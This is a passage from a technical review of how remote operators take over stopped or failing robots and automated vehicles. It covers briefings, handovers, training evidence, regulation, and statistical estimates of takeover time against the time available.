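An aid can also tell an operator that no action is needed. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people watched videos from three to nine automated vehicles at once and decided which ones needed help from another operator. Each video had a timer that ran while the vehicle stood still, a short message explaining the stop, and a coloured border that normally turned amber after 10 seconds. In the last event of each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert for one vehicle.

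Without the alert, participants called for help more often, whether or not the vehicle needed it. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss vehicles that needed help. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (correlation of 0.83). Bogg and Birrell suggest that an unexplained stop creates tension that people want to resolve, and that doing something feels more responsible than waiting. The amber border reassured participants that the vehicle had registered the delay.

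Another explanation is that participants had learned to expect amber after 10 seconds and took its absence for a fault. In that case the experiment measured the effect of a broken alert, and people who had never had the alert might behave differently. Calling for help also had no downside for participants, whereas in a working control centre an unnecessary call would take up another operator's time.

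The text messages had the strongest influence on whether participants intervened. When the message stated that the vehicle needed assistance, participants intervened 92 per cent of the time, and when it did not, they did not intervene 94 per cent of the time. More than half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. The message gave the reason for the stop but did not report progress, which participants wanted to know.

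Bogg and Birrell recommend confirming that all is well when the vehicle is working as expected and sending no message when its assessment is uncertain. Silence is risky, though, because it could also mean that the connection has dropped, so a message such as "Cause unknown" would be clearer.

### Recovering what happened before

The operator has not seen what the robot did before she connected. A replay can show her, but she has to search it for the important moments. Watching the last minute at five times normal speed takes 12 seconds, and a failed attempt that lasted three seconds goes by in 0.6 seconds. She also stops watching the live video during the replay.

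In 2005, St. John, Smallman and Manes compared replay with a written list of significant changes. Their participants monitored aircraft on a simulated military display, were interrupted, and then had to find out what had changed. Replay helped little, and people recovered better with the list. Viewers of a fast replay still have to notice each change among everything else that moves, and people easily miss changes they are not looking for.

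Reading time increases in proportion to a list's length. Adults read roughly four words a second, so five entries of six words take about seven or eight seconds. The list also contains only what the software detects, so if the robot pushed a plate sideways without registering the contact, the operator would not learn about it from the list.

Written summaries and replays can work together. In 2006, Scott, Mercier and colleagues designed recovery aids that let people supervising several drones return to past events after an interruption. An operator could likewise read that the robot's third attempt failed, then open a three-second clip of that attempt at normal speed. The clip is probably worth the time when the current view does not show how the situation arose, as with the displaced plate. If a van has parked in front of a delivery robot, the operator can see the problem without reviewing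 past events.

### Handovers between people

Air traffic controllers routinely take over traffic they have not been watching, following a Federal Aviation Administration procedure. The incoming controller first studies the displays alone. The outgoing controller, who is still responsible for the aircraft, then briefs her from a checklist and answers her questions. She states when she takes responsibility, and he reviews the position with her before he leaves. The procedure lets her understand the traffic before she is responsible for it, but it occupies two controllers during the handover.

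In 2004, Emily Patterson and colleagues compared handovers at NASA's mission control, nuclear power plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre, and identified 21 strategies. For example, incoming staff looked at the current state before the briefing and asked questions during it, and staff postponed handovers at critical moments. The researchers observed these strategies but did not test which ones prevent mistakes.

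I-PASS is a method hospital doctors use to hand over patients. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might happen, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points. In 2014, Starmer, Spector and colleagues reported on nine hospitals that introduced the method for doctors training in pediatrics.

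| Outcome | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Spoken handover per patient | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Over 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent, while handovers took practically the same time. The study compared periods before and after the change, but the hospitals also trained their staff and campaigned for better handovers, so the order of the items may not explain all of the improvement. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals.

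A remote operator does not have two and a half minutes for a briefing, and a robot cannot answer questions well. Three features of human handovers should still transfer: starting with how serious the situation is, preparing the operator for what could go wrong next, and having her repeat the essentials. The robot can also remain responsible during the briefing, as the outgoing controller does, by holding its position until the operator confirms that she is ready.

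### Explanations that a machine writes

In 2021, Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova tested what a robot should explain after a failure. People without expertise saw a household robot fail at picking up and moving objects, and had to identify the problem and a solution. They did best when the explanation included both the circumstances of the failure and the robot's previous actions. An operator would learn more from "reached the cup but could not grasp it because a bowl is in the way" than from "grasp failed". The researchers also trained a program to write such explanations, and people found them as useful as hand-written ones, even for an office that was not in its training data.

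Language models can write about a much wider range of failures. AHA (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2025) takes images of a robot's attempt at a task and writes whether it failed and why. The researchers trained it on simulated tasks that they had deliberately made fail, for example by making the gripper lose its hold, so they knew the cause of each failure and could check the model's explanations against it. They did not measure whether these explanations helped operators who had just connected take over sooner or make fewer mistakes, and that question seems to remain open in 2026.

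A model that works from images also misses what the operator cannot see. If a glass is a millimetre above the rack but looks as if it is resting on it, the model may describe it as resting there. The operator then reads a confident sentence that agrees with her mistaken impression, so she has less reason to test it.

People often follow wrong advice even from simple software. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, about half of the participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and Bogg and Birrell's participants nearly always did what the message implied. Fluent text could make this worse, because it makes a guess look as certain as a sensor reading. A fixed form with the entry "cause: unknown" makes the missing information obvious.

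The safest display would probably take its facts directly from the robot's records and use a language model only to suggest the cause. It should label the suggestion as a guess and place it beside the image or force reading that supports it. Mercado and colleagues' results support showing uncertainty, but only if the stated uncertainty is accurate, so developers would have to check how often the model is right when it writes "probably".

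### A ten-second briefing for a stopped robot

People speak at about 150 words a minute, so ten seconds leave room for 25 words. A spoken briefing suits the operator at the dishwasher because she can watch the video while she listens. It could consist of six items:

| Words | Time | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| "Right hand holding a glass." | 2.0 s | She must know this before she touches anything, because opening the hand would drop the glass |
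| "Loading dirty dishes." | 1.2 s | The picture does not show whether the glass is going in or out, and every later choice depends on it |
| "Glass hit something, probably a prong." | 2.4 s | The recorded contact comes before the guess about its cause |
| "Three tries failed." | 1.2 s | This stops her from repeating the movement and prepares her for a different one |
| "Suggest lifting first." | 1.2 s | She hears the proposal after the evidence, so she can judge it |
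| "Left hand automatic, gripping rack." | 2.0 s | She needs this as soon as she starts to move the robot |

The last item should stay on the screen until the left hand changes state, since she could easily forget it while concentrating on the glass. A list of the three attempts, with clips, should be one click away. The battery level, the map and the robot's speed can wait until she asks for them, unless one of them caused the stop.

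Before taking control, the operator says what she is about to do, for example "dirty glass, lifting it". This takes about two seconds and gives the control centre's software or a colleague a chance to catch a misunderstanding. The robot must be stable and holding its grip throughout. If it is still moving, it should stop before the briefing begins.

The order is a proposal based on several kinds of work, and nobody seems to have tested it on operators. A trial should count dropped glasses and wrong first moves as well as measure takeover time, because Graf's participants took over fastest when they understood least.

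## What experience and training change

The ten-second briefing for the dishwasher is meant for an operator who already knows how a rack holds a glass and how the robot's hand lets go. A newcomer would need a longer briefing and more time to picture what it describes. Practice can teach this background, but it speeds up some parts of a takeover much more than others.

### How experts take in more at a glance

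In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed three people a chess position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. A master placed about 16 of the 25 or so pieces correctly, a good club player about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, each of them placed only three or four correctly.

The chess master's memory was therefore no better in general. He recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a king sheltered behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one item. The players' timing supports this, since pieces they put down within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because one defended the other. The experiment had only three players, but later ones found much the same. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled the later experiments in 1996 and found that stronger players kept a small advantage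 even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

An unfamiliar home is much more orderly than a random chessboard. Plates stand in racks and cups open at the top, so an operator who has worked in a hundred kitchens should keep most of her advantage in the next one. The position of a failed robot can be closer to the random board. If its elbow has wedged under a drawer handle while its hand holds a saucepan lid, she has probably never seen that arrangement and has to trace the arm joint by joint, as a beginner would.

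Stored patterns can also hold an expert back. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players a problem with a well-known solution and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the well-known solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. An operator who recognises "glass caught on a prong" within a second may likewise keep looking at the prong when the cause is a plate behind it.

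### New and experienced drivers

Experienced drivers adjust where they look to suit the road. David Crundall and Geoffrey Underwood recorded drivers' eye movements in 1998 and found that experienced drivers scanned more widely on a busy dual carriageway than on quieter roads, whereas new drivers scanned about as widely on every road. Drivers who have often seen cars join from a slip road know to check it.

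Driving experience seems to help after a takeover. In a 2016 simulator experiment, Timothy Wright and colleagues found that experienced drivers regained situational awareness sooner than inexperienced ones when a Level 3 car handed back control.

In British driver training, new drivers are often said to take up to two seconds longer than experienced drivers to react to a developing hazard. At 50 km/h, a car covers 28 metres in that time. Two seconds is the upper limit, and the usual difference is probably smaller. Some of the gap comes from judgement, because novices often see a hazard in time but are slow to act on it.

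### Short courses in anticipating hazards

Drivers can learn part of this skill without years on the road. The best-studied course is Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), a short computer programme for new drivers. For example, they see a plan view of a lorry parked just before a crossing and mark where a pedestrian might be hidden and where a driver should look. In a 2009 trial on real roads, Anuj Pradhan, Donald Fisher and colleagues found that trained drivers looked at the places that mattered 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for untrained drivers.

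Even after training, these drivers missed about a third of what they should have checked. Glassman, Yahoodik and colleagues (2022) likewise write in *Booster Dose of Attention Training Program for Young Novice Drivers* that computer courses improve new drivers' anticipation of latent hazards but still leave them short of a full score.

The gain from training lasts at least a few weeks. In a test of a revised version of RAPT, drivers' scores fell during the month after training but stayed above their pre-training level and above the scores of an untrained group. Drivers who took another course, which teaches people to predict what will happen next in a traffic scene, showed no significant loss between nine days and about ten weeks after training. That course also did not make drivers more confident, which matters because drivers who overrate a new skill might take more risks.

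A Dutch project collected data on 2,372 learner and new drivers over 15 years. Simulator training in hazard awareness improved their driving in the simulator and during supervised lessons, but the effect disappeared once they had their licences and drove alone. Their driving was more strongly and lastingly associated with personal characteristics than with training.

The hardest test of training is whether it reduces crashes. When NHTSA, the US road safety agency, gave RAPT to newly licensed teenagers, it could not confirm that the course delayed their first crash, and it found no effect on traffic violations. Over the following year, crash rates were roughly a quarter lower for the trained young men, but were not lower for the young women. Nobody has a good explanation for that difference, so it may be partly chance.

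These trials trained teenagers who had barely started driving. An operator who already drives well has less to gain from a course on parked lorries, but she may be just as new to noticing what a robot's elbow is about to hit. The Dutch result suggests that she should also keep getting feedback after the course, because drivers applied what they had learned only while someone was watching. A control centre can provide this more easily than a driving school because it records every session.

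### Practising the takeover itself

Takeover practice mostly teaches drivers what the request sounds like, which button or pedal returns control, and what the car does while they reach for it. In 2018, Daniele Sportillo, Alexis Paljic and Luciano Ojeda trained 60 people with either a user manual, a simple simulator with a fixed seat, or a virtual-reality headset, then tested all of them in a more realistic simulator. The kind of training affected how well they took over, and the manual was the least effective. People preferred the headset, which is small enough to store at a car dealership.

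The same researchers then tested 16 people on public roads after training them with a video tutorial, an augmented-reality programme or virtual reality. Those trained with augmented or virtual reality seemed to respond to takeover requests faster than those who watched the video. With five or six people in each group, the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the 2018 trial's finding that practising once is better than hearing an explanation.

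Not much practice seems to be necessary. The time people need for a repeated task tends to follow a curve known as the power law of practice:

T = a × N^(−b)

Here T is the time for the Nth attempt, a is the time for the first, and b sets how fast people improve. If a first takeover takes 10 seconds and each doubling of practice cuts the time by 20 per cent, b is about 0.32. The second attempt then takes 8 seconds, the fourth 6.4, the eighth 5.1 and the sixteenth 4.1, so the time falls by almost five seconds over the first eight attempts but only one second over the next eight. Andrew Heathcote and colleagues argued in 2000 that the law is partly a product of averaging many people together, and that individuals follow an exponential curve. That curve also flattens, so early attempts still help most. Drivers in takeover experiments did gain a lot from a single earlier attempt.

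Learning the procedure does not teach people to judge the situation in front of them, and some of the Volvo drivers crashed despite their classroom training. A company that trains operators until they connect quickly may have trained only the easier part of the job. The remaining hours are probably better spent practising failures that differ every time, as they were for the pilots who trained on engine and rudder faults in mixed order.

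### The first 500 kilometres of remote driving

The best data on how people learn to drive remotely come from Vay, a company that delivers rental cars by remote driving. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) followed 25 of its trainees over 14,292 kilometres of daytime city driving in Las Vegas. Safety drivers in the cars took over 183 times because of trainees' mistakes, or once every 78 kilometres on average.

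These interventions were most frequent in the first 200 kilometres, mainly because trainees braked late for signs or reacted late to other road users. The rate fell steeply until about 400 or 500 kilometres and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy found no significant difference between drivers with 200 to 500 kilometres of experience and those with 500 to 800. At the trainees' average speeds, 200 kilometres takes about 11 hours of driving and 500 kilometres about 24.

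Most of the mistakes were minor. In 104 of the 183 cases, another road user would have had to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or the trainee would have broken a lesser rule, such as stopping at a stop sign. Only two mistakes carried a significant chance of damage to the car.

Eleven of 19 remote drivers who answered a questionnaire also named braking as a challenge, because they could not feel the car slow down and found distance and speed hard to judge on a screen. New drivers compensated by braking early, and one driver with over 1,000 kilometres' experience lined up a marking on the screen with the stop line. Drivers with more than 3,000 kilometres described braking as second nature.

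It is less clear what the trainees learned. They drove the same part of the city throughout, so some of the improvement may be knowledge of particular junctions, which would not carry over to another town. Safety drivers may also have stepped in sooner with people they knew were new. More experienced drivers accelerated hard more often, which Hans and Adamy interpret as better control, though it could equally mean that they had become less careful. Hans, the first author, works for Vay.

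Remote drivers' estimates of how long it takes to adapt vary widely. For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed sixteen remote drivers from five companies and interviewed four people. Some felt used to the signal delay after one or two drives, others after six to eight weeks, and one said it took up to six months "until your brain is fully re-programmed". One estimated about 500 kilometres, the distance at which the Las Vegas curve flattened, but the two figures may not be independent because so few companies employ remote drivers. Interviewees also said that even experts had to drive every day to keep the skill.

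Each company had its own training programme and did not share it. The interviews suggested that hardly any of these programmes prepared drivers for stress, although 69 per cent of questionnaire respondents found remote driving more stressful than sitting in the car as a safety driver.

One interviewee could not imagine wanting to swap drivers during a trip, because getting one's bearings takes time. This suggests that trained remote drivers avoid cold takeovers when they can. The Las Vegas curve includes no cold takeovers because the trainees drove continuously. A driver with 500 kilometres' experience might still be slow to understand a street that appears on her screen without warning.

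### Video games and spatial ability

In a 2007 study of 33 surgeons, James Rosser and colleagues found that those who had once played video games for more than three hours a week made 37 per cent fewer errors in a course of keyhole-surgery exercises and finished 27 per cent faster. As in teleoperation, a keyhole surgeon watches a screen while moving tools she cannot see directly. But people with steady hands may be more inclined to play games, so the study does not show that gaming would improve an operator's performance.

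Spatial ability seems to matter when the camera and the robotic arm point in different directions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2007 that people who were better at imagining a scene from another viewpoint did better at some tasks with a simulated space-station arm. A company that tests applicants for this skill would be mistaken to reject people on the result alone, because practice narrows many such differences and a camera mounted in line with the operator's hands removes much of the need for the skill.

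There appears to be no published research on how quickly people improve with practice at taking over a household robot partway through a task. Even for driving a car remotely, a much more established job, Germany's federal road research institute (BASt) found hardly any scientific publications on what makes a person suitable and competent.

### What the law requires

Legislators have had to write training rules without this evidence. Germany and California have both done so recently.

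| | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs training | Remote drivers | Remote drivers and remote assistants |
| Main content | Eleven topics, including taking over and returning control, signal delay, workload and situational awareness | The automated driving system, when to pass a problem on, the operator's tools, and each type of task assigned |
| Who trains them | The company that holds the vehicle | The manufacturer of the automated system |
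| Minimum hours or distance | None | None |
| Afterwards | Regular checks on accompanied, recorded or simulated drives | A current record of who is certified for which task |

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) sets Germany's rules for remote driving from December 2025 to November 2030. Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held a licence for three years, and control only one vehicle at a time. Companies must also pay for independent research into how the work affects their drivers, with a final report due three years after they register a vehicle. The first reports are unlikely to appear before the end of 2028.

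The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulation *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows a company testing automated vehicles on public roads to assign a request only to someone it has trained, assessed and certified for that type of request. The earlier version in the California Code of Regulations only required manufacturers to certify that operators had enough training to do their duties safely. The DMV adopted the new requirements in April 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others later, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

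In the United Kingdom, Hardin and colleagues note, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has recommended specific training for remote drivers.

California's approach fits the research on expertise better, because people learn patterns from particular kinds of situation, and an operator who is good at handling closed streets may be a beginner at flooded ones. Germany's regular checks deal better with skills that fade. But neither set of rules sets a minimum distance, so a company could in principle certify someone after 100 kilometres, when the Las Vegas trainees were still making most of their mistakes.

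### What training can and cannot shorten

Training should most reliably shorten the handling steps, which are recognising the request, finding the controls, lining up the arms and checking which functions are still automatic. These steps are the same every time, and people get most of the benefit within a few attempts.

Operators also learn to search the scene faster, but only with many hours in similar places. An experienced operator looks first at the kerb and the gap in the fence, where delivery robots usually get stuck. She will lose some of that advantage in a type of building she has never worked in, and she may not notice.

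Practice cannot give an operator information that isn't on the screen, such as the force of the robot's grip, and even an expert has to watch a car for a while to judge its speed. But an expert may know better what to ask for and which small movement to try first.

Good training may even lengthen some takeovers. A beginner may start at once in a familiar kitchen, while someone who has dropped a few glasses in practice checks the robot's left hand first. A company that scores trainees mainly on speed would teach them to skip that check. It could instead have them take over from recordings of real takeover requests, paused where the robot stopped, and score whether their first action would have been safe.

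## Estimating the time a cold takeover needs

No experiment appears to have timed a cold takeover of a household robot from the request to the first safe action, so a company that needs a figure has to build one from parts. Some parts have been measured, though often in a different task, and others are guesses. The estimate is useful only if it shows which parts were measured and which were guessed.

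### Six stages and how far they overlap

| Stage | It ends when | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | The operator has live video and controls | A spoken briefing that starts before the video |
| Orient | She knows what kind of place it is and where each camera points | The briefing |
| Understand the surroundings | She knows what is moving and what the machine could hit | The briefing |
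| Find the machine's state and the cause of the failure | She knows what it is holding, which functions are still automatic and why it stopped | Looking at the surroundings |
| Align the controls | Her inputs match the machine's posture | Looking, if motors do the aligning |
| First safe action | She has given a sensible answer or made a safe first movement | Nothing |

The last stage often ends later than takeover time, which stops at the first deliberate input whether or not that input is safe.

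If she does not pause between stages, the total has two limits:

slowest stage ≤ total time ≤ sum of all stages

The total takeover time equals the longest stage if all the stages overlap completely, and the sum of the stages if none overlap. The takeover cannot be as short as the longest stage in practice, because the operator cannot look before she has a picture or act safely before she has looked. It is safer to start with the sum and subtract only the overlaps the equipment allows.

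### A stopped car that needs one answer

Suppose a driverless car has stopped on a city street and its operator receives a 12-word question: "Is the object in the lane just ahead an empty plastic bag?" She answers yes or no, and the car keeps controlling its own motion.

| Stage | Mean (standard deviation) | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | 2.0 s (1.0) | Both assumed |
| Orient | 1.0 s (0.5) | Both assumed |
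| Read the question | 3.0 s (1.0) | Mean from measured reading speed, deviation assumed |
| Look at the scene and choose | 5.8 s (3.0) | Mean measured in Mutzenich's monitor experiment, deviation assumed |
| Align the controls | 0 | Not needed for a yes-or-no button |
| Confirm the answer | 1.0 s (0.5) | Both assumed |

Most of the assumed deviations are between a third and a half of the mean. In takeover experiments with drivers, the deviations ranged from about a third to nearly nine-tenths of the mean, so the assumed ones may be too small.

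Means add up whether or not the stages are related, which gives a total of 12.8 seconds. If the stages are independent, so that being slow at one says nothing about the others, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add up:

1.0² + 0.5² + 1.0² + 3.0² + 0.5² = 11.5

The standard deviation of the total is the square root of 11.5, or 3.4 seconds. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a 99th percentile of about 23 seconds. A sum of lognormal times is not exactly lognormal, but the approximation is close enough for inputs this rough.

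Adding the stages' medians or 99th percentiles gives the wrong total. With a lognormal distribution for each stage, the medians add up to 11.6 seconds, but the median of the total is about 12.4. A stage's median doesn't reflect how long its slow cases last, and with five stages there is a good chance that at least one runs long. The 99th percentiles add up to 33 seconds, ten more than the 99th percentile of the total, because an operator who is unusually slow at reading the question is unlikely to be unusually slow at all the other stages.

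That reasoning fails if the same people are slow throughout. In the UK simulator study, the drivers who were slow after one activity tended to be slow after others. A poor connection or a confusing street could also delay several stages at once. With the same correlation ρ between every pair of stages, the variance becomes

variance of total = Σ sᵢ² + 2ρ Σ sᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of a stage and the second sum covers each pair of stages once. Suppose that drivers behind the stopped car begin to overtake dangerously after 30 seconds, which is another assumption.

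| Correlation between stages | Standard deviation of total | 99th percentile | Answers later than 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 s | 23 s | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 4.9 s | 28 s | 0.6% |
| 1 | 6.0 s | 33 s | 1.6% |

The mean is 12.8 seconds in every row, but the share of late answers is about 50 times higher in the last row than in the first. Assuming full correlation is a convenient, cautious choice when nobody has measured the correlation, because the standard deviations then add up.

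The estimate also assumes a very simple desk. Nick and colleagues' participants in Karlsruhe took 28.1 seconds on average to label an obstacle (standard deviation 6.8), more than twice the mean in this estimate. If their times are lognormally distributed, the 99th percentile is about 48 seconds, excluding the time to connect. A company whose operators have to read a dashboard and find the obstacle on a plan should start from that figure, because a measurement of the whole task already includes the overlaps and correlations between its steps.

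### A robot holding a glass

The robot at the dishwasher gives its operator more to do, and fewer of the inputs come from measurements.

| Stage | Mean (standard deviation) | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | 3 s (1) | Both assumed |
| Orient | 2 s (1) | Both assumed |
| Understand the surroundings | 17 s (8) | Mean measured by Graf on street scenes, deviation assumed |
| Hear the briefing on state and cause | 10 s (1) | Calculated from speaking speed, deviation assumed |
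| Align the controls | 8 s (4) | Both assumed |
| State the plan and make a small test movement | 6 s (2) | Both assumed |

If the stages don't overlap, the mean takeover time is 46 seconds. The 99th percentile is about 72 seconds if the stages are independent and 99 seconds if they are fully correlated.

Listening to the briefing while looking at the kitchen would save nearly ten seconds and bring the mean down to about 36 seconds. If a leader arm also moved itself into the robot's posture during that time, the mean would fall to just under 30. But she may not be able to do all this at once. In Mutzenich's experiment, people given an extra rear-view picture to watch knew less about the scene, and a briefing could also distract her from the video.

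The 17 seconds is the least reliable of the borrowed figures, because Graf's participants stopped looking while they still knew little about the scene. Using the 35 seconds they took with his full interface would raise the total to 64 seconds. A kitchen also has nearer obstacles than a street but usually less traffic, so the estimate could be too long or too short.

Even 99 seconds is acceptable if the robot can hold the glass for five minutes before its motors overheat, which is again an assumption. But if the glass is slipping through the fingers at a millimetre a second, with only 2 centimetres left in the grip, the operator has 20 seconds. The robot has to tighten its grip or lower the glass by itself, because she will probably still be looking around when the glass falls.

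### A machine that is still moving

If a machine keeps moving while the operator connects, she has less time left to act. Suppose a delivery robot is travelling at 1.5 metres a second towards someone 6 metres away, and the operator only has to press a stop button. If connecting takes an average of 2 seconds, orienting 1 and pressing the button 1, each with a standard deviation of half its mean, she needs 4 seconds on average.

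| Case | Mean | 99th percentile, independent stages | 99th percentile, fully correlated stages | Time available (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, one yes-or-no answer | 12.8 s | 23 s | 33 s | 30 s |
| Stopped robot holding a glass, no overlap | 46 s | 72 s | 99 s | 300 s |
| Moving delivery robot, stop button only | 4 s | 8 s | 11 s | 4 s |

More than four in ten operators would press the button too late, and the robot also needs some distance to brake. A car at 50 km/h would travel 178 metres in the 12.8 seconds that the yes-or-no question takes. Better briefings or training are unlikely to close a gap of that size, so the machine has to stop by itself before anyone starts a cold takeover.

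### Comparing the time needed with the time available

Marberger, Mielenz and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison for drivers of automated cars in *Understanding and applying the concept of Driver availability in automated driving*. They proposed measuring a driver's availability as the time budget minus the time that driver needs for a safe takeover. A driver who needs 6 seconds and gets 10 has an availability of 4 seconds, and a negative number means the request came too late. For a remote operator, availability should be a distribution rather than a single number, because the same request may leave one operator with plenty of time and another with none.

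It is difficult to predict how long even a driver will need to take over. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a model that Gold and colleagues built from 753 simulator takeovers. The model predicted takeover time from the time budget, the traffic density, the lane, the driver's age and how often the driver had taken over before. Its typical error was 0.81 seconds, and it explained 43 per cent of the variation. Cold takeovers by remote operators vary in more ways, and nobody has a comparable data set for them.

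The estimate also has to include a buffer, which is the time left after the driver's first input. In a simulator experiment with 57 drivers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, found that safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds. They divide it into a safety buffer, in which the driver finishes braking or changing lane, and a comfort buffer, in which nothing urgent remains. But every request came 7 seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle, so the drivers with long buffers were those who had taken over quickly. They may have done well because they were better or more alert drivers, and a slow driver given the same buffer might do worse.

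Nuclear regulators have a more developed method. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), its guidance NUREG-1852, which covers jobs such as opening a valve by hand after a fire. Plant staff first calculate how long they have before the fire causes damage that would prevent a safe shutdown. A randomly chosen crew then carries out the job against the clock, from noticing the alarm to checking that the valve has had its effect. The condition is

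demonstrated time + margin ≤ time available

An action is feasible if a crew can do it in time, and reliable if different crews can repeatedly do it in time under varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows only that the action is feasible. The time margin allows for what the drill leaves out, such as smoke, a locked door or a slower crew.

In 2004, the NRC asked six experts how large the margin should be to give high confidence of a low failure rate, for example 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 attempt in 100 fails. They found no data they could use directly, but their judgements suggested a margin equal to the demonstrated time, so that the time available is at least twice the time taken in the drill. The NRC later dropped the rule it was drafting and warns that a factor of 2 is not always right.

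In the first two cases here, twice the mean is 26 and 92 seconds, and both values fall between the independent and fully correlated 99th percentiles. This gives some support for using the factor as a rough check, but the result depends on the assumed deviations. The experts' factor applies to a timed drill, not a desk estimate. They discussed an extreme case in which staff had estimated 30 minutes and a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90.

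Newer nuclear methods compare the distribution of the time an action requires with the distribution of the time available. The NRC's Integrated Human Event Analysis System divides an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and includes the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance on estimating both distributions from data and expert knowledge. Suh et al. (2021) argue that a single best estimate of the time available is not enough in a severe accident, because nobody knows exactly how the accident will develop.

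If both times are lognormal and independent, the probability of being late is

P(late) = Φ((μᵣ − μₐ) / √(σᵣ² + σₐ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, r stands for the time required and a for the time available. For the stopped car with independent stages, μᵣ is 2.52 and σᵣ is 0.26. If the 30 seconds is only a median, with a σₐ of 0.3, the limit lies between 22 and 41 seconds about two-thirds of the time. The chance of a late answer rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 80, although the operator is no slower. Effort spent on finding out how long other drivers really wait could therefore improve the estimate more than another experiment on operators.

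Timing should also start when the machine fails. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* separates the delay before operators receive a cue from the time they take to respond. If a robot spends 40 seconds trying to free a glass before it requests help, the operator has 40 fewer seconds to take over before the robot's motors can no longer hold on.

### What evidence-accumulation models add

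The stage method treats "look at the scene and choose" as a single block of time. Evidence-accumulation models describe what happens inside it. A person gathers noisy evidence, for example that the object ahead is flat and moves in the wind, and acts when the total reaches a boundary. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, give the standard form as

dD = v dt + c dW

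where D is the evidence so far, v is the average rate at which it builds up, and c dW is random noise. (They write σ for c.) With one possible action and a boundary at a, the mean decision time is a/v and its variance is ac²/v³. Time for seeing the picture and moving the hand comes on top.

By these formulas, a poor picture lengthens the slowest takeovers most. If fog or a bad connection halves v, the mean time for looking and choosing would double from 5.8 to 11.6 seconds. Its variance would grow eightfold, raising the standard deviation from 3.0 to 8.5 seconds. The mean of the whole takeover would rise from 12.8 to 18.6 seconds, while the 99th percentile, if the stages are independent, would double from 23 to 47 seconds.

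But people do not always wait for more evidence. In the model, the participants at the German junction who decided as quickly in fog as in clear weather had lowered the boundary and so acted on less evidence. A lower boundary may also explain why drivers with short time budgets respond faster and often worse.

The models cannot yet be relied on to estimate how long a cold takeover needs. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites the 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues as finding them the most promising explanation of how drivers respond to takeovers. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) fitted one to simulator drivers who chose to take control from an automated car. But Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications on other traffic decisions and found that most had not tested their models on new data. Most of those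 that estimated the models' parameters also pooled all participants, which hides the differences between fast and slow people that shape the tail of the distribution of takeover times.

When a person has only one possible action, such as braking, response times alone also cannot show whether they started closer to the boundary or had a lower boundary. A model fitted to the Swedish crashes might therefore reproduce how late the trusting drivers steered without showing whether they expected the car to act or wanted more evidence first.

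### Testing the estimate with unannounced trials

A company can check its estimate by sending operators realistic requests during ordinary shifts. The operators should know such trials happen but not when. The scenes should come from recordings or a simulator, so that a wrong answer harms nobody. A real request should interrupt the trial at once.

In its advice on drills, the NRC warns against choosing only the most recently trained crews, gathering the tools in one place beforehand, or fixing a valve that is usually stiff. Trials with remote operators should likewise use people chosen at random, controls left wherever the last task left them, and the normal network connection. Each scene should be new to the operator, because people get faster when they see the same situation again. Some trials should follow a long quiet period and others a run of similar requests.

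Before the trials, several people should independently decide which first actions are safe in each scene. An operator then succeeds only if she takes one of those actions within the time available. "I can't tell" should be an allowed answer, since it may be the right one when the picture is fogged. When the judges disagree about a scene, the company should leave it out of the score but still record how long operators take, because real requests include such scenes.

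Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. To have 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 takeover in 100 fails, a company needs 299 independent trials without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If one trial fails, it needs 473 in total. By the same calculation, twenty successful trials are compatible with a failure rate of 14 per cent. A team of thirty could complete 299 trials if each person did about ten, but repeated trials with the same person are not fully independent, so the confidence would be lower.

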